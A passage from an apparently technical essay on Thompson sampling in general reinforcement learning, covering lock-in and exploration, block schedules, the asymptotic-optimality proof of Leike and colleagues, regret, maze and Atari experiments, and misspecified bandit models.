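Take a mixture $\xi$, add it to the class as a hypothesis with weight $1-\delta$, and multiply the weights of all the others by $\delta$. The new mixture is $(1-\delta)\,\xi + \delta\,\xi = \xi$, so the agent's predictions are the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of $\xi$ after any history $h$ is

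$$w(\xi \mid h) = (1-\delta)\,\frac{\xi(h)}{\xi(h)} = 1-\delta$$

No evidence can change it, whatever the agent does. Whenever the agent draws $\xi$, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a block.

Suppose the agent at the door treats the mixture of G and B as a separate hypothesis with weight 0.99. The weight of G alone falls to $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, and the average number of draws before the door opens rises from 20 to 2,000. The convergence guarantee still holds because it does not bound the speed of convergence. In return, the agent scores well under its own prior. A small enough $\delta$ brings both the value that $\xi$ assigns to Thompson sampling and its Legg-Hutter score arbitrarily close to their maximums.

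Without this device, the score can be terrible. Leike and colleagues describe $n$ bandit problems with $n+1$ arms each. The first arm always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. One other arm, different in each problem, gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm. But the best arm under each hypothesis is the one that gives 1, so Thompson sampling tries about $n/2$ arms before it finds the right one. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and one pull for each arm it tries, it loses about 50 units of reward in the first hundred steps, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses half a unit.

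The example also shows that a Thompson sampling agent learns only as a by-product of taking actions that would be best if some hypothesis were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where this works badly. One of $k$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. A further action gives a reward of at most one half, and the exact amount reveals which one it is. No hypothesis makes that further action the best choice, so $q$ is zero and Thompson sampling never takes it, but tries the others one by one instead.

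The same thing can happen at the door. Suppose the room has a window, and looking through it costs one step's reward but shows whether G or B is true. Under G the best policy is to open the door without looking, and under B it is to stay without looking, because each hypothesis is already certain about what lies behind the door. A Thompson sampling agent with only these two hypotheses never looks. It eventually opens the door blind. The Bayes-optimal agent does look, because that plan is worth

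$$0.99 \times (0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5) \approx 0.520$$

which is more than the 0.5 it gets from staying. With a window, then, the Bayes-optimal agent escapes lock-in at once and without risk. A Thompson sampling agent that holds the mixture as a hypothesis with weight 0.99 very probably looks too, since it probably draws the mixture first. So this addition delays tests that are dangerous under the agent's beliefs, and makes cheap and informative ones possible.

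### Why one draw lasts for a whole block

Opening the door takes one action, so the agent would not need to commit to G for 459 steps. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would have an even chance of opening the door within 14 steps instead of 14 blocks. But many tests take more than one step, and drawing this often would keep the agent from completing them.

Suppose the only way to test a hypothesis is a plan of ten consecutive steps. The hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, all the others call for an action that departs from the plan at every step, and the weights do not change along the way. An agent that samples one hypothesis and follows it for all ten steps carries out the plan with probability 0.1. If it instead resampled at every step, it would have to draw the same hypothesis ten times in a row, which has probability $10^{-10}$.

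Russo and colleagues describe an environment designed to show this effect. The agent starts in the middle of a chain of states, with $N$ steps to either end. A reward is at one of the ends, with equal probability, and the agent knows everything except which one. If it draws a hypothesis once per episode, it walks straight to one end and knows where the reward is after a single episode. If it draws at every step, it moves left or right at random until it reaches an end, which takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes, or about a million for $N = 20$. The gap is smaller in their simulations with a less informative prior, where the agent also has to learn how its moves work, but it still grows with the length of the chain. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) reports a similar contrast for a related problem, with about $2N$ episodes for one random draw per episode and on the order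 of $2^N$ for methods that look only one step ahead or add random actions.

Ortega and Braun, whose agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, recognized this difficulty. They consider a true hypothesis and a false one that make the same predictions in one region of the environment and different predictions in another. The false hypothesis's policy keeps the agent in the first region, where it finds no evidence against that hypothesis. To reach the second region, the agent must follow the true hypothesis's policy for long enough. They remark that nobody knows beforehand which policy to run or for how long.

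The agent follows each draw for an effective horizon, which is long enough for tests that matter to its value. If a plan is worth appreciably more than $\varepsilon_t$ under the drawn hypothesis, a large part of its payoff must arrive within that block, so the agent follows the plan long enough to see whether it does. Because $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks, the agent eventually follows its draws long enough to test ever smaller advantages.

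Committing to a plan has a drawback even in harmless environments, because the agent keeps following the plan after seeing evidence against it. Leike and colleagues expect that resampling at every step could give a stronger form of convergence, but only under strong assumptions about the discount function.

### Other schedules

Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that an agent using fixed blocks may never learn the best policy if the blocks are too short, and wastes the data that arrive during each block if they are too long. Even with a good fixed length, the agent may lose some reward at every switch, so total regret can keep growing in proportion to time. For discounted problems, they suggest a length of the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is shorter than the effective horizon of Leike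 and colleagues, since 37% of the total discount weight still lies beyond 100 steps.

Many algorithms use blocks that grow. Some start a new block when the number of visits to a state-action pair has doubled. This rule doesn't work in general environments, where no state occurs twice.

A resampling schedule that depends on what the agent sees can also break an equality that many proofs about Thompson sampling rely on. When the agent draws a hypothesis, the hypothesis has the same probability distribution as the truth, given the agent's beliefs. The reward per step it predicts for its best policy therefore equals, on average, what the best policy for the true environment achieves. Osband and Van Roy show with a small example that this equality can fail over a whole block. An agent has only one action, which always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. A block ends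 at the first reward, or after 1,000 steps without one. If the action gives 0 but the agent has drawn the hypothesis that it gives 1, the hypothesis overestimates the reward for 1,000 steps. In the opposite case, it underestimates the reward for only one step. Each case has probability 1/4, so over the first 1,000 steps the drawn hypotheses predict, on average, almost 250 more units of reward than the agent receives. A published proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári had overlooked this problem, and Osband and Van Roy suggest treating its theorem as a conjecture. The blocks of Leike and colleagues avoid the problem because their length depends only on the time and the discount function.

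The agent in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) also commits to a hypothesis for a block of steps, but the block's length is random. At every step, the agent draws a new hypothesis with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise keeps the current one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a block lasts 100 steps on average. The ten-step plan with a weight of 0.1 would then succeed with a probability of about 0.09, nearly as high as under full commitment. The choice of $1-\gamma$ is justified because the undiscounted sum of the rewards in a block equals, on average, the discounted reward of the policy that the agent follows in it.

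Xu and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ if the designer sets $\gamma$ closer to 1 for longer lifetimes. They tested the method in RiverSwim, a row of six states where the agent starts at the left end. The reward is 0.005 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the agent has to keep swimming right to find the better reward. Over 50 runs, the random schedule did about as well as one based on visit counts, and much better than one that doubles the length of each block. In a second version, with more complicated observations and neural networks, random redrawing brought average regret down towards zero. A network that took a random action 10% of the time kept losing reward at a constant rate.

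The guarantee does not cover the door, because Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run, under which no mistake is permanent.

### Thompson sampling in mazes and video games

Thompson sampling did less well in the most direct experiments on its general version. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) placed agents in the corner of a 10-by-10 maze. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and walking over an empty tile carried a penalty of 1. The agents knew the maze's layout but not the dispenser's location, so they began with a uniform prior over one hypothesis per tile. Averaged over 50 runs, Thompson sampling collected less reward than an approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent, and its results varied a lot. According to *AIXIjs* (2017),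 the thesis that accompanies the paper, Thompson sampling took many more steps to "get off the ground".

Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. Under every hypothesis, the best policy is to walk to one tile and wait there. The Thompson sampling agent does so for a whole block, although a single step without reward is already good evidence that the dispenser is somewhere else. After six of these steps, the odds that the dispenser is on that tile rather than on any given unvisited one have fallen by a factor of $4^6 = 4{,}096$. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving because it plans with the mixture, which shifts its weight to unvisited tiles.

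The other reason is that the planning software could look only six steps ahead, and the experimenters also used six steps as the block length. If the agent drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser further away, it saw no reward within reach and did nothing useful. At most 28 of the 100 tiles lie within six moves of the starting corner, so most early draws were of this kind. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.99. At that value, the rule of Leike and colleagues would require blocks of several hundred steps and a planner that can see equally far. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a short-sighted version of Thompson sampling than about the rule itself.

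Thompson sampling did better when both agents had 100 milliseconds of computing time per action and looked ten steps ahead. It plans with one hypothesis instead of the whole mixture, so each simulated future takes less computation, and the gap between the two agents narrowed.

No test is forbidden in these mazes, and with a uniform prior the Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to stop searching before it finds the only dispenser. The experiment therefore leaves out the problem that Thompson sampling is meant to solve. The same paper does include an example of that problem, in a maze of 20 by 20 tiles whose layout the agent also had to learn. There, the approximate Bayes-optimal agent settled at an inferior dispenser and never discovered a better one.

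Sampling did better in later work with neural networks. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares an agent that samples its model of an Atari game from a posterior with otherwise identical agents that always use their current model and take occasional random actions. In Freeway, a game with rare rewards, the sampling agent quickly learned the best policy. An agent that took many random actions learned much more slowly, and one that took few settled on a worse policy. But an Atari game restarts after a loss, so a bad sample in these experiments could not permanently harm the agent.

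## What the convergence theorem proves

At the door, a single draw of G settles the question. In other environments the evidence can be noisy, the class can contain infinitely many hypotheses, and an informative test can take hundreds of steps. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling converges even then. For every environment $\mu$ in the agent's countable class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_t)\right] \to 0 \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

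Here $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy, $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*_\mu$ is the best value any policy can attain in $\mu$ from that history. The expectation is over the randomness of the environment and the agent's draws.

The theorem holds for any prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight, even a dogmatic prior, and for any discounts with a finite sum. The environment may have hidden states, never repeat itself, and contain traps, though an agent in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites this theorem when it names Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge.

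Because the gap always lies between 0 and 1, the theorem is equivalent to saying that, for any tolerance, the probability that the gap exceeds it goes to zero. In the door example, where G is true and has weight 0.05, the gap at the start of a block is about 0.475 if the door is still closed and 0 once the agent has opened it. The expected gap after $n$ blocks is therefore about $0.475 \times 0.95^n$, which is 0.23 after 14 blocks and 0.047 after 45. It falls because the door is still closed in fewer runs, while the gap in those runs stays at about 0.475.

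### An argument for deterministic environments

In an informal argument, Leike sorts the hypotheses by what happens when the agent follows their best policies in the true environment. Some of these policies are nearly optimal there, so drawing one of those hypotheses does no harm. Other hypotheses, such as a luring hypothesis, predict more reward than the agent can get in the true environment. When the agent acts on one of them, it receives less reward than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight.

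Hypotheses that underestimate rewards, such as forbidding ones, are harder to remove because the agent may receive exactly the rewards they predict. They lose weight when the agent draws a better hypothesis and earns more than they predict. The true hypothesis's weight does not vanish, so the agent always has a chance of drawing it.

In deterministic environments, this is nearly a full proof, since one wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis. But in a noisy environment, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, and it is hard to say how much evidence a bad policy will produce. Leike and colleagues therefore compare the hypotheses' predictions about the agent's whole future instead.

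### The proof

The first step is to show that the posterior weights converge. If percepts came from the mixture, the expected weight of each hypothesis after the next percept would equal its current weight. For example, if an agent gives G a weight of 0.05 before opening the door, then under the mixture that weight becomes 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 with probability 0.95, so its expected value is still 0.05. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one.

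The percepts come from $\mu$, not the mixture, but the probability of every event under the mixture is at least $w(\mu)$ times its probability under $\mu$. An event with probability zero under the mixture therefore has probability zero under $\mu$, so the weights also converge in the true environment.

The weight of the true hypothesis also stays away from zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) explain why in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. In the true environment, the inverse of this weight is a martingale, so it converges to a finite number. By a standard martingale inequality, the probability that the weight ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most 1/10, and the probability that it ever falls to a hundredth is at most 1/100.

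Eventually, a finite set of hypotheses holds all but a small share $\delta$ of the weight, and each member's weight stays above some positive number $w_{\min}$. The true hypothesis is in this set, and the other members depend on what the agent has observed.

The next step uses a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins about merging opinions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. If a mixture gives the truth positive weight, the total variation distance between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities goes to zero, even for events that concern the whole infinite future. This holds for any policy the agent actually follows. Leike and colleagues apply the theorem to Thompson sampling itself, including all its future draws, and conclude that the surviving hypotheses come to make the same predictions about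 what will happen to the agent.

A Bayes-optimal agent has this kind of agreement too, and gains nothing from it. If it never opens the door, G and B predict the same future for it from the start, so their distance is zero. A Thompson sampling agent is certain to open the door eventually, so G and B predict different futures for it even while the door is closed. G predicts that a reward of 1 will come and B predicts that it never will, and the distance between them is 1. Weighted by 0.05 and 0.95, their average distance from the mixture is

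$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

This number cannot change while the door stays closed. The hypotheses can only come to agree if the agent opens it.

The general argument has the same form. Let $\rho$ and $\nu$ be surviving hypotheses, and let $d$ be the distance between the predictions of $\rho$ and $\mu$ under $\nu$'s best policy. The agent draws $\nu$ with probability at least $w_{\min}$ in the current block, and again with probability at least $w_{\min}$ in the next. The proof counts two draws because an effective horizon that starts in the middle of one block can reach into the next. So the distance between the predictions of $\rho$ and $\mu$ about what the agent will experience is at least $w_{\min}^2\, d$. This distance goes to zero, so $d$ does too.

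We can infer little about policies that the agent rarely follows unless the agreement is very close. For $d$ to fall below 0.02 when $w_{\min} = 0.05$, the predictions about the agent's actual future must agree to within 0.00005. When $w_{\min} = 0.001$, they must agree to within 0.00000002.

Once the surviving hypotheses agree about one another's best policies, they also agree about how much these are worth. Let $\beta$ be a small number. When the predictions for a policy differ by less than $2\beta$ over the effective horizon, and rewards beyond the horizon contribute at most $\beta$, the values differ by less than $3\beta$. Write $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ for the best policies under $\mu$ and $\rho$. If the agent draws $\rho$, then

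$$V^*_\mu \;<\; V^{\pi_\mu}_\rho + 3\beta \;\le\; V^*_\rho + 3\beta \;<\; V^{\pi_\rho}_\mu + 6\beta$$

The first inequality holds because the policy that is best in reality is worth almost as much under $\rho$. The second holds because no policy does better under $\rho$ than $\rho$'s own best policy, and the third because that policy is worth almost as much in reality as under $\rho$. The agent therefore follows a policy whose value is within $6\beta$ of the best, whichever surviving hypothesis it draws. This bound fails with probability at most $6\delta$, and both $\beta$ and $\delta$ can be made arbitrarily small by waiting long enough.

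### Where the proof needs the true hypothesis

The proof uses realizability at several points. The weights converge under the mixture, and this carries over to the true environment only because $w(\mu)$ is positive, which the Blackwell-Dubins theorem also requires. Later, the agent must keep drawing $\mu$, because otherwise the other hypotheses could be wrong about the best policy. The guarantee does not cover an agent whose class omits the true environment.

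Realizability is a strong requirement when the environment includes other learning agents, because the class must contain the policies of agents that also reason about the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a large enough class in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. With this class, Thompson sampling agents that do not know the environment converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

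The agent does not have to identify the true hypothesis. Leike and colleagues remark that the weights generally concentrate on hypotheses the agent cannot tell apart from the truth. Suppose the room also has a switch that lights a lamp and pays nothing, and two hypotheses differ only about the colour of the lamp. No best policy presses the switch, so both hypotheses keep their weights forever, without harming the agent's performance. BayesExp, an agent from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, would press the switch because it sets aside periods for gaining as much information as possible.

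### Convergence in mean, on average over time, and almost surely

Asymptotic optimality comes in several versions, which differ in how the gap has to vanish.

| Version | What goes to zero | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, in almost every run | No |
| In mean | The gap at step $t$, averaged over runs | Yes |
| Weak | The gap averaged over steps 1 to $t$ (the Cesàro average), in almost every run | Unknown in 2016 |

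"Almost every run" means with probability one. Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent with two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays. The agent pulls the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average gap over time goes to zero because bad pulls become rare, but the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps in every run, so the agent is not optimal in mean.

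An example of the opposite case is an agent whose gap is 1 throughout the stretch from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$ with probability $1/n$, independently for each $n$, and otherwise 0. Its expected gap goes to zero. But the probabilities $1/n$ have an infinite sum, so almost every run contains infinitely many stretches where the gap is 1. At the end of each one, the gap has been 1 on at least half of the steps so far, so the average over time cannot converge to zero.

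A deterministic agent cannot meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", where a long run covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight (29 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$). The proof then changes the environment so that, after that point, such a run unlocks a reward of 1 per step. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at least 0.25 below the optimum from then on. The proof works because the designer of the environment can calculate when a deterministic agent will stop. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less, but there is no point at which it stops for good.

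For some discounts, deterministic agents cannot meet even the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$ for step $k$, where the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Leike explains that the agent must explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, infinitely often, so if each horizon is a fixed fraction of its age, exploration never becomes a negligible part of its time. Convergence in mean avoids this because it only requires long explorations to become improbable. The theorem for Thompson sampling therefore needs no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

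### A costly test that the agent keeps repeating

Leike and colleagues developed an example with Stuart Armstrong to show why Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. The agent starts in a home state, where action $\beta$ gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps it there. Action $\alpha$ gives no reward and moves the agent to a second state, where $\beta$ returns it home, also without reward. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, taking $\alpha$ again in the second state gives no reward, and neither does the step home that follows. In the environment $\nu_k$, the same is true before step $k$, but afterwards the second $\alpha$ leads to a higher reward.

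Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is true. The best policy is then to stay at home, and each $\nu_k$ is a delayed hypothesis that later becomes a luring one. No evidence can count against $\nu_k$ until step $k$. The agent eventually draws a hypothesis whose step has passed and takes $\alpha$ twice. The test fails and refutes every such $\nu_k$, but others reach their steps later, so the agent tests again. With probability one, it does this infinitely often.

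The loss is clearest after the first $\alpha$. The agent would now do best to turn back, which is worth $\gamma/2$, but it has committed itself to the drawn hypothesis for the whole block and goes on, which is worth at most $\gamma^2/2$. Each test therefore produces a gap of at least

$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma^2}{2}$$

The gap is 0.125 for $\gamma = 0.5$ but only about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A longer path would make the gap larger. If the agent had to take fifty unrewarded steps after the first $\alpha$ instead of two, the gap at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be about 0.19, and the test would still be worthwhile under a hypothesis that predicted a reward of 1 per step at the end.

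These gaps recur forever without shrinking, so the gap does not converge to zero in a typical run. It still converges in mean because the tests become rare. The untested hypotheses hold a shrinking share of the weight, as in the earlier example of a doubtful action tried at step 100.

The total weight of the untested hypotheses declines because the prior weights have a finite sum, not because of any observation. As $t$ grows, less and less of that sum belongs to hypotheses that postpone their change beyond step $t$. The same reasoning applies to the delayed hypotheses at the door. The agent can't refute them ahead of time, but it eventually passes the step at which most of them predict a change.

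### Agents that converge in almost every run

In 2016 nobody knew whether any randomising agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. In 2019 Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that one could, using an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but at each step it may instead take an action from an "expedition", a plan of some length $m$ that maximises the information it expects to gain. It does so with probability proportional to that expected gain, up to a limit of $\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$.

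Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition rather than committing to it in advance, so it avoids the forced second step that prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and its exploration tends to zero. The proof requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

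The drawback is that Inq takes a very long time to complete long tests. For a ten-step expedition, the limit is 1/1,100 per step. If nothing else leads the agent to take the same actions, it completes a given attempt with probability at most $1{,}100^{-10}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. The Thompson sampling agent in the earlier ten-step example completes its plan in one block out of ten. In the mazes from the earlier experiments, again with planning limited to six steps, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid and better on a 20-by-20 grid.

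*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a guarantee for almost every run more simply, but the guarantee allows a small permanent loss. Its agent predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment, chooses the action with the highest prediction, and takes random actions at a constant rate. If its predictors include the correct one, the gap eventually stays within a chosen $\varepsilon$ with probability one. The proof allows random actions at a rate of up to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, which is one step in 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. At that rate, the agent would almost never complete a long plan by chance, so this result is also about the distant limit.

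### Regret and recoverability

Regret is a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality because it counts the total undiscounted reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. In HeavenHell, an agent that makes the wrong first move has a regret of $m$ after $m$ steps, even though no other later actions would have earned it more reward.

Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per step goes to zero, if the environment is recoverable and the discounts are well behaved. An environment is recoverable if

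$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\mu}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)\right]\right| \to 0$$

The first expectation is over histories produced by the best policy, and the second is over histories produced by any other policy $\pi$. The condition requires that an agent that behaves badly up to step $t$ and then switches to the best policy has nearly the same expected future reward as one that followed the best policy all along.

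In the door example, whether the environment is recoverable depends on which hypothesis is true. If G is true, an agent that has wasted a thousand steps in the room can still open the door and receive 1 per step, so the environment is recoverable. If B is true, opening the door once permanently lowers the best attainable value from 0.5 to 0, so the environment is not recoverable. Thompson sampling opens the door under either hypothesis, and if B is true, its regret then grows by 0.5 per step forever.

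By the main theorem, the agent eventually does nearly as well as possible from its current situation. Recoverability means that this situation hardly affects how well it can do, so its discounted value approaches that of the best policy followed from the start. The conditions on the discounts extend this result to undiscounted sums of rewards. Every step must have positive weight, the weights must not increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. An agent that gave some steps no weight could forgo the rewards at those steps without lowering its value. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

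Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent needs fifty steps without reward to undo a mistake. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses 39% of its value whenever it makes the mistake, and recoverability fails because this loss never shrinks. With a weight of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ for step $t$, the horizon grows, and the loss from the same fifty steps falls to 22% at step 10,000 and 2.5% at step one million. Under such discounts, finite-state environments are recoverable if the agent can always return to every state that matters in the long run.

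Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the true environment can have linear regret, because it discounts future rewards. Suppose it must choose once between 0.5 per step forever and 1 per step for a hundred steps followed by nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.5 and the second about 0.63, so the agent takes the second. After 10,000 steps it has earned 100 units of reward, whereas the first option would have given it 5,000.

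Low regret does not imply optimality in mean either. The agent that pulls the bad slot machine at powers of two has a regret of only 20 after its first million steps.

### Speed and uncountable classes

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and no single rate could hold for the whole class. In the example with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the class contains, for any deadline $T$, an environment in which the better path opens at exactly step $T$. The agent has no evidence of the path before then, and if $T$ is large, the agent will probably not test it in the next block, so its gap at the deadline is still large. Narrower classes do have rates, such as the bound of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ for tasks with fixed-length episodes.

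The theorem also guarantees nothing about any finite period. Leike describes any finite number of steps as irrelevant to asymptotic optimality, so an agent could act randomly for a million years, then start Thompson sampling, and still have the same guarantee. This fits badly with discounting, because the guarantee may take effect only long after a new agent's effective horizon. Leike and colleagues would have preferred finite-time guarantees but think they are probably impossible without further assumptions.

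The proof covers only countable classes of hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a possible value of a coin's bias between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives every single value zero weight, including the true one. The proof divides by the weight of the true hypothesis and takes the minimum over the weights of the surviving hypotheses, so both steps fail. Thompson's original rule works with such continuous unknowns, and other proofs show that it learns well on slot machines. Leike and colleagues leave the extension to general environments to future work and expect it to need different methods.

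## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

The convergence theorem assumes realizability, and a small change to the door example shows what can happen without it. Suppose opening the door is good, but the only hypothesis that predicts this also predicts a reward of 0.51 for staying in the room, where the true reward is 0.5. Hypothesis B is right about the room but wrong about the door, and has a weight of 0.95. If the agent draws B first, it stays and receives 0.5, which rules out the other hypothesis. Every later draw then returns B, and the door stays closed forever. An error of 0.01, harmless in itself, therefore causes Thompson sampling to lock in with probability 0.95.

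In a noisy environment, no single reward is conclusive, and the outcome depends partly on chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out every possible outcome for a two-armed bandit and an agent with two hypotheses, neither of which has to be true.

### Two hypotheses that are each right about one arm

Each arm's rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. A hypothesis gives a mean reward for each arm. The agent draws a new hypothesis at every pull, so a block lasts one step.

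Let $g_i$ be the true mean of arm $i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be its means under hypotheses A and B. A pull of arm $i$ changes the logarithm of the odds of A against B by an average of

$$\Delta_i = \frac{(g_i-b_i)^2-(g_i-a_i)^2}{2}$$

Dai and colleagues call this average the drift. It is positive if A's prediction for that arm is closer to the truth and negative if B's is.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
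| True mean | 1 | 2 |
| Mean under A | 1 | 0 |
| Mean under B | 0 | 2 |
| Drift towards A | +0.5 | −2 |

Under A the better arm is arm 1, and data from arm 1 favour A; the same holds for B and arm 2. A typical pull of arm 1 multiplies the odds of A by about 1.6, which makes the next pull of arm 1 more likely. A typical pull of arm 2 divides those odds by about 7.4.

This is the self-confirming regime. Dai and colleagues prove that the weight of A converges to either 1 or 0, each with positive probability. If it converges to 0, the agent settles on arm 2, the better arm. If it converges to 1, the agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses 1 unit of reward per pull, so its regret grows in proportion to time. It keeps believing that arm 2 gives no reward, and because A is exactly right about arm 1, the rewards it receives give it no reason to doubt this.

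At the original door, the weight of G stayed at 0.05 however long the agent waited, so the agent was certain to draw G eventually. Here B loses weight while the agent pulls arm 1, because B is wrong about that arm. This error is enough to eliminate B even though it is right about arm 2, the arm that matters. Starting from equal weights, about 14 typical pulls of arm 1 in a row bring the weight of A to 0.999. Adding up the chances of drawing B at each later step then gives at least an 86% chance that the agent never pulls arm 2 again.

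Which hypothesis the agent settles on depends on the initial weights and early luck. If A has weight $p$, the average drift toward A is $0.5p - 2(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.8$. The weight of A tends to rise when it is above 0.8 and fall when it is below. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues give this balance point as the probability of settling on A, but by their theorem that probability depends on the starting weights. The balance point is high because the evidence for B is strong, and a high balance point makes A harder to reach.

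The version of Thompson sampling for general environments settles even faster, because it follows each draw for an effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and blocks of 459 steps, a first draw of A leads to 459 pulls of arm 1. These pulls raise the log-odds of A by about 230 and leave B with a weight of around $10^{-100}$. A first draw of B makes the weight of A similarly negligible. The probability that the agent settles on the worse arm is therefore almost exactly the prior weight of A.

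### Other true means, other regimes

With the same two hypotheses, different true means lead to different behaviour.

| True means | Drift, arm 1 | Drift, arm 2 | Regime | Long-run behaviour | Loss per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +0.5 | −2 | Self-confirming | One arm for ever, decided by chance | 1 or 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.2 | Uniform dominance | Arm 1 for ever | 0.3 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Self-defeating | Switches for ever | 0.33 |

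Under uniform dominance, one hypothesis is closer to the truth on both arms, and its weight converges to 1 from any starting point. In the second row this is A, which gives the worse arm the higher mean, so the agent always ends up on that arm. If the true means were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, A's weight would still converge to 1, but the agent would end up on the better arm. The two-arm summary of Dai and colleagues lists zero average regret for this regime, but that holds only if the remaining hypothesis gives the better arm the higher mean, which being more accurate does not ensure.

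In the self-defeating regime, each hypothesis loses weight when the agent acts on it. Pulls of arm 1 favour B, which makes the agent more likely to pull arm 2, and pulls of arm 2 favour A, which makes it more likely to pull arm 1. The probability distribution of the weights converges, but in any single run the weights keep fluctuating. For the opposing drifts to cancel in the long run, the agent must pull arm 1 two thirds of the time, so it loses an average of 0.33 per pull however much data it collects.

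The convergence proof does not rule this out, because posterior weights need not converge if the agent's prior excludes the true distribution, as Esponda and Pouzo (2014) point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*.

Dai and colleagues apply their classification to a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers react to prices. The seller has two hypotheses about the general level of demand and learns only from sales at the prices it charges. For example, it might believe that raising the price by one unit lowers sales by one unit, and that demand at a price of zero is either 12 or 8. The best price is then 6 under the first hypothesis and 4 under the second.

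If true demand is 7.5 minus half the price, customers are less sensitive to price than either hypothesis assumes. At a price of 6, the seller sells 4.5 units on average, which is closer to the high-demand prediction of 6 than to the low-demand prediction of 2. At a price of 4, it sells 5.5 units on average, which is closer to the low-demand prediction of 4 than to the high-demand prediction of 8. Sales at each price therefore favor the hypothesis under which that price is best, so the seller eventually settles permanently on one price. The high price earns an average of 27 per period and the low price 22.

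If true demand is 12.5 minus 1.5 times the price, customers are more sensitive to price than the seller thinks. The seller sells 3.5 units at the high price and 6.5 at the low one, and each result supports the hypothesis that favors the other price. The seller therefore switches between the two prices forever, even though the demand curve never changes.

### Adding the true hypothesis

We now add the true hypothesis T to the earlier bandit with true means 1 and 2. T predicts exactly these means. We give A and B a weight of 0.495 each and T a weight of 0.01.

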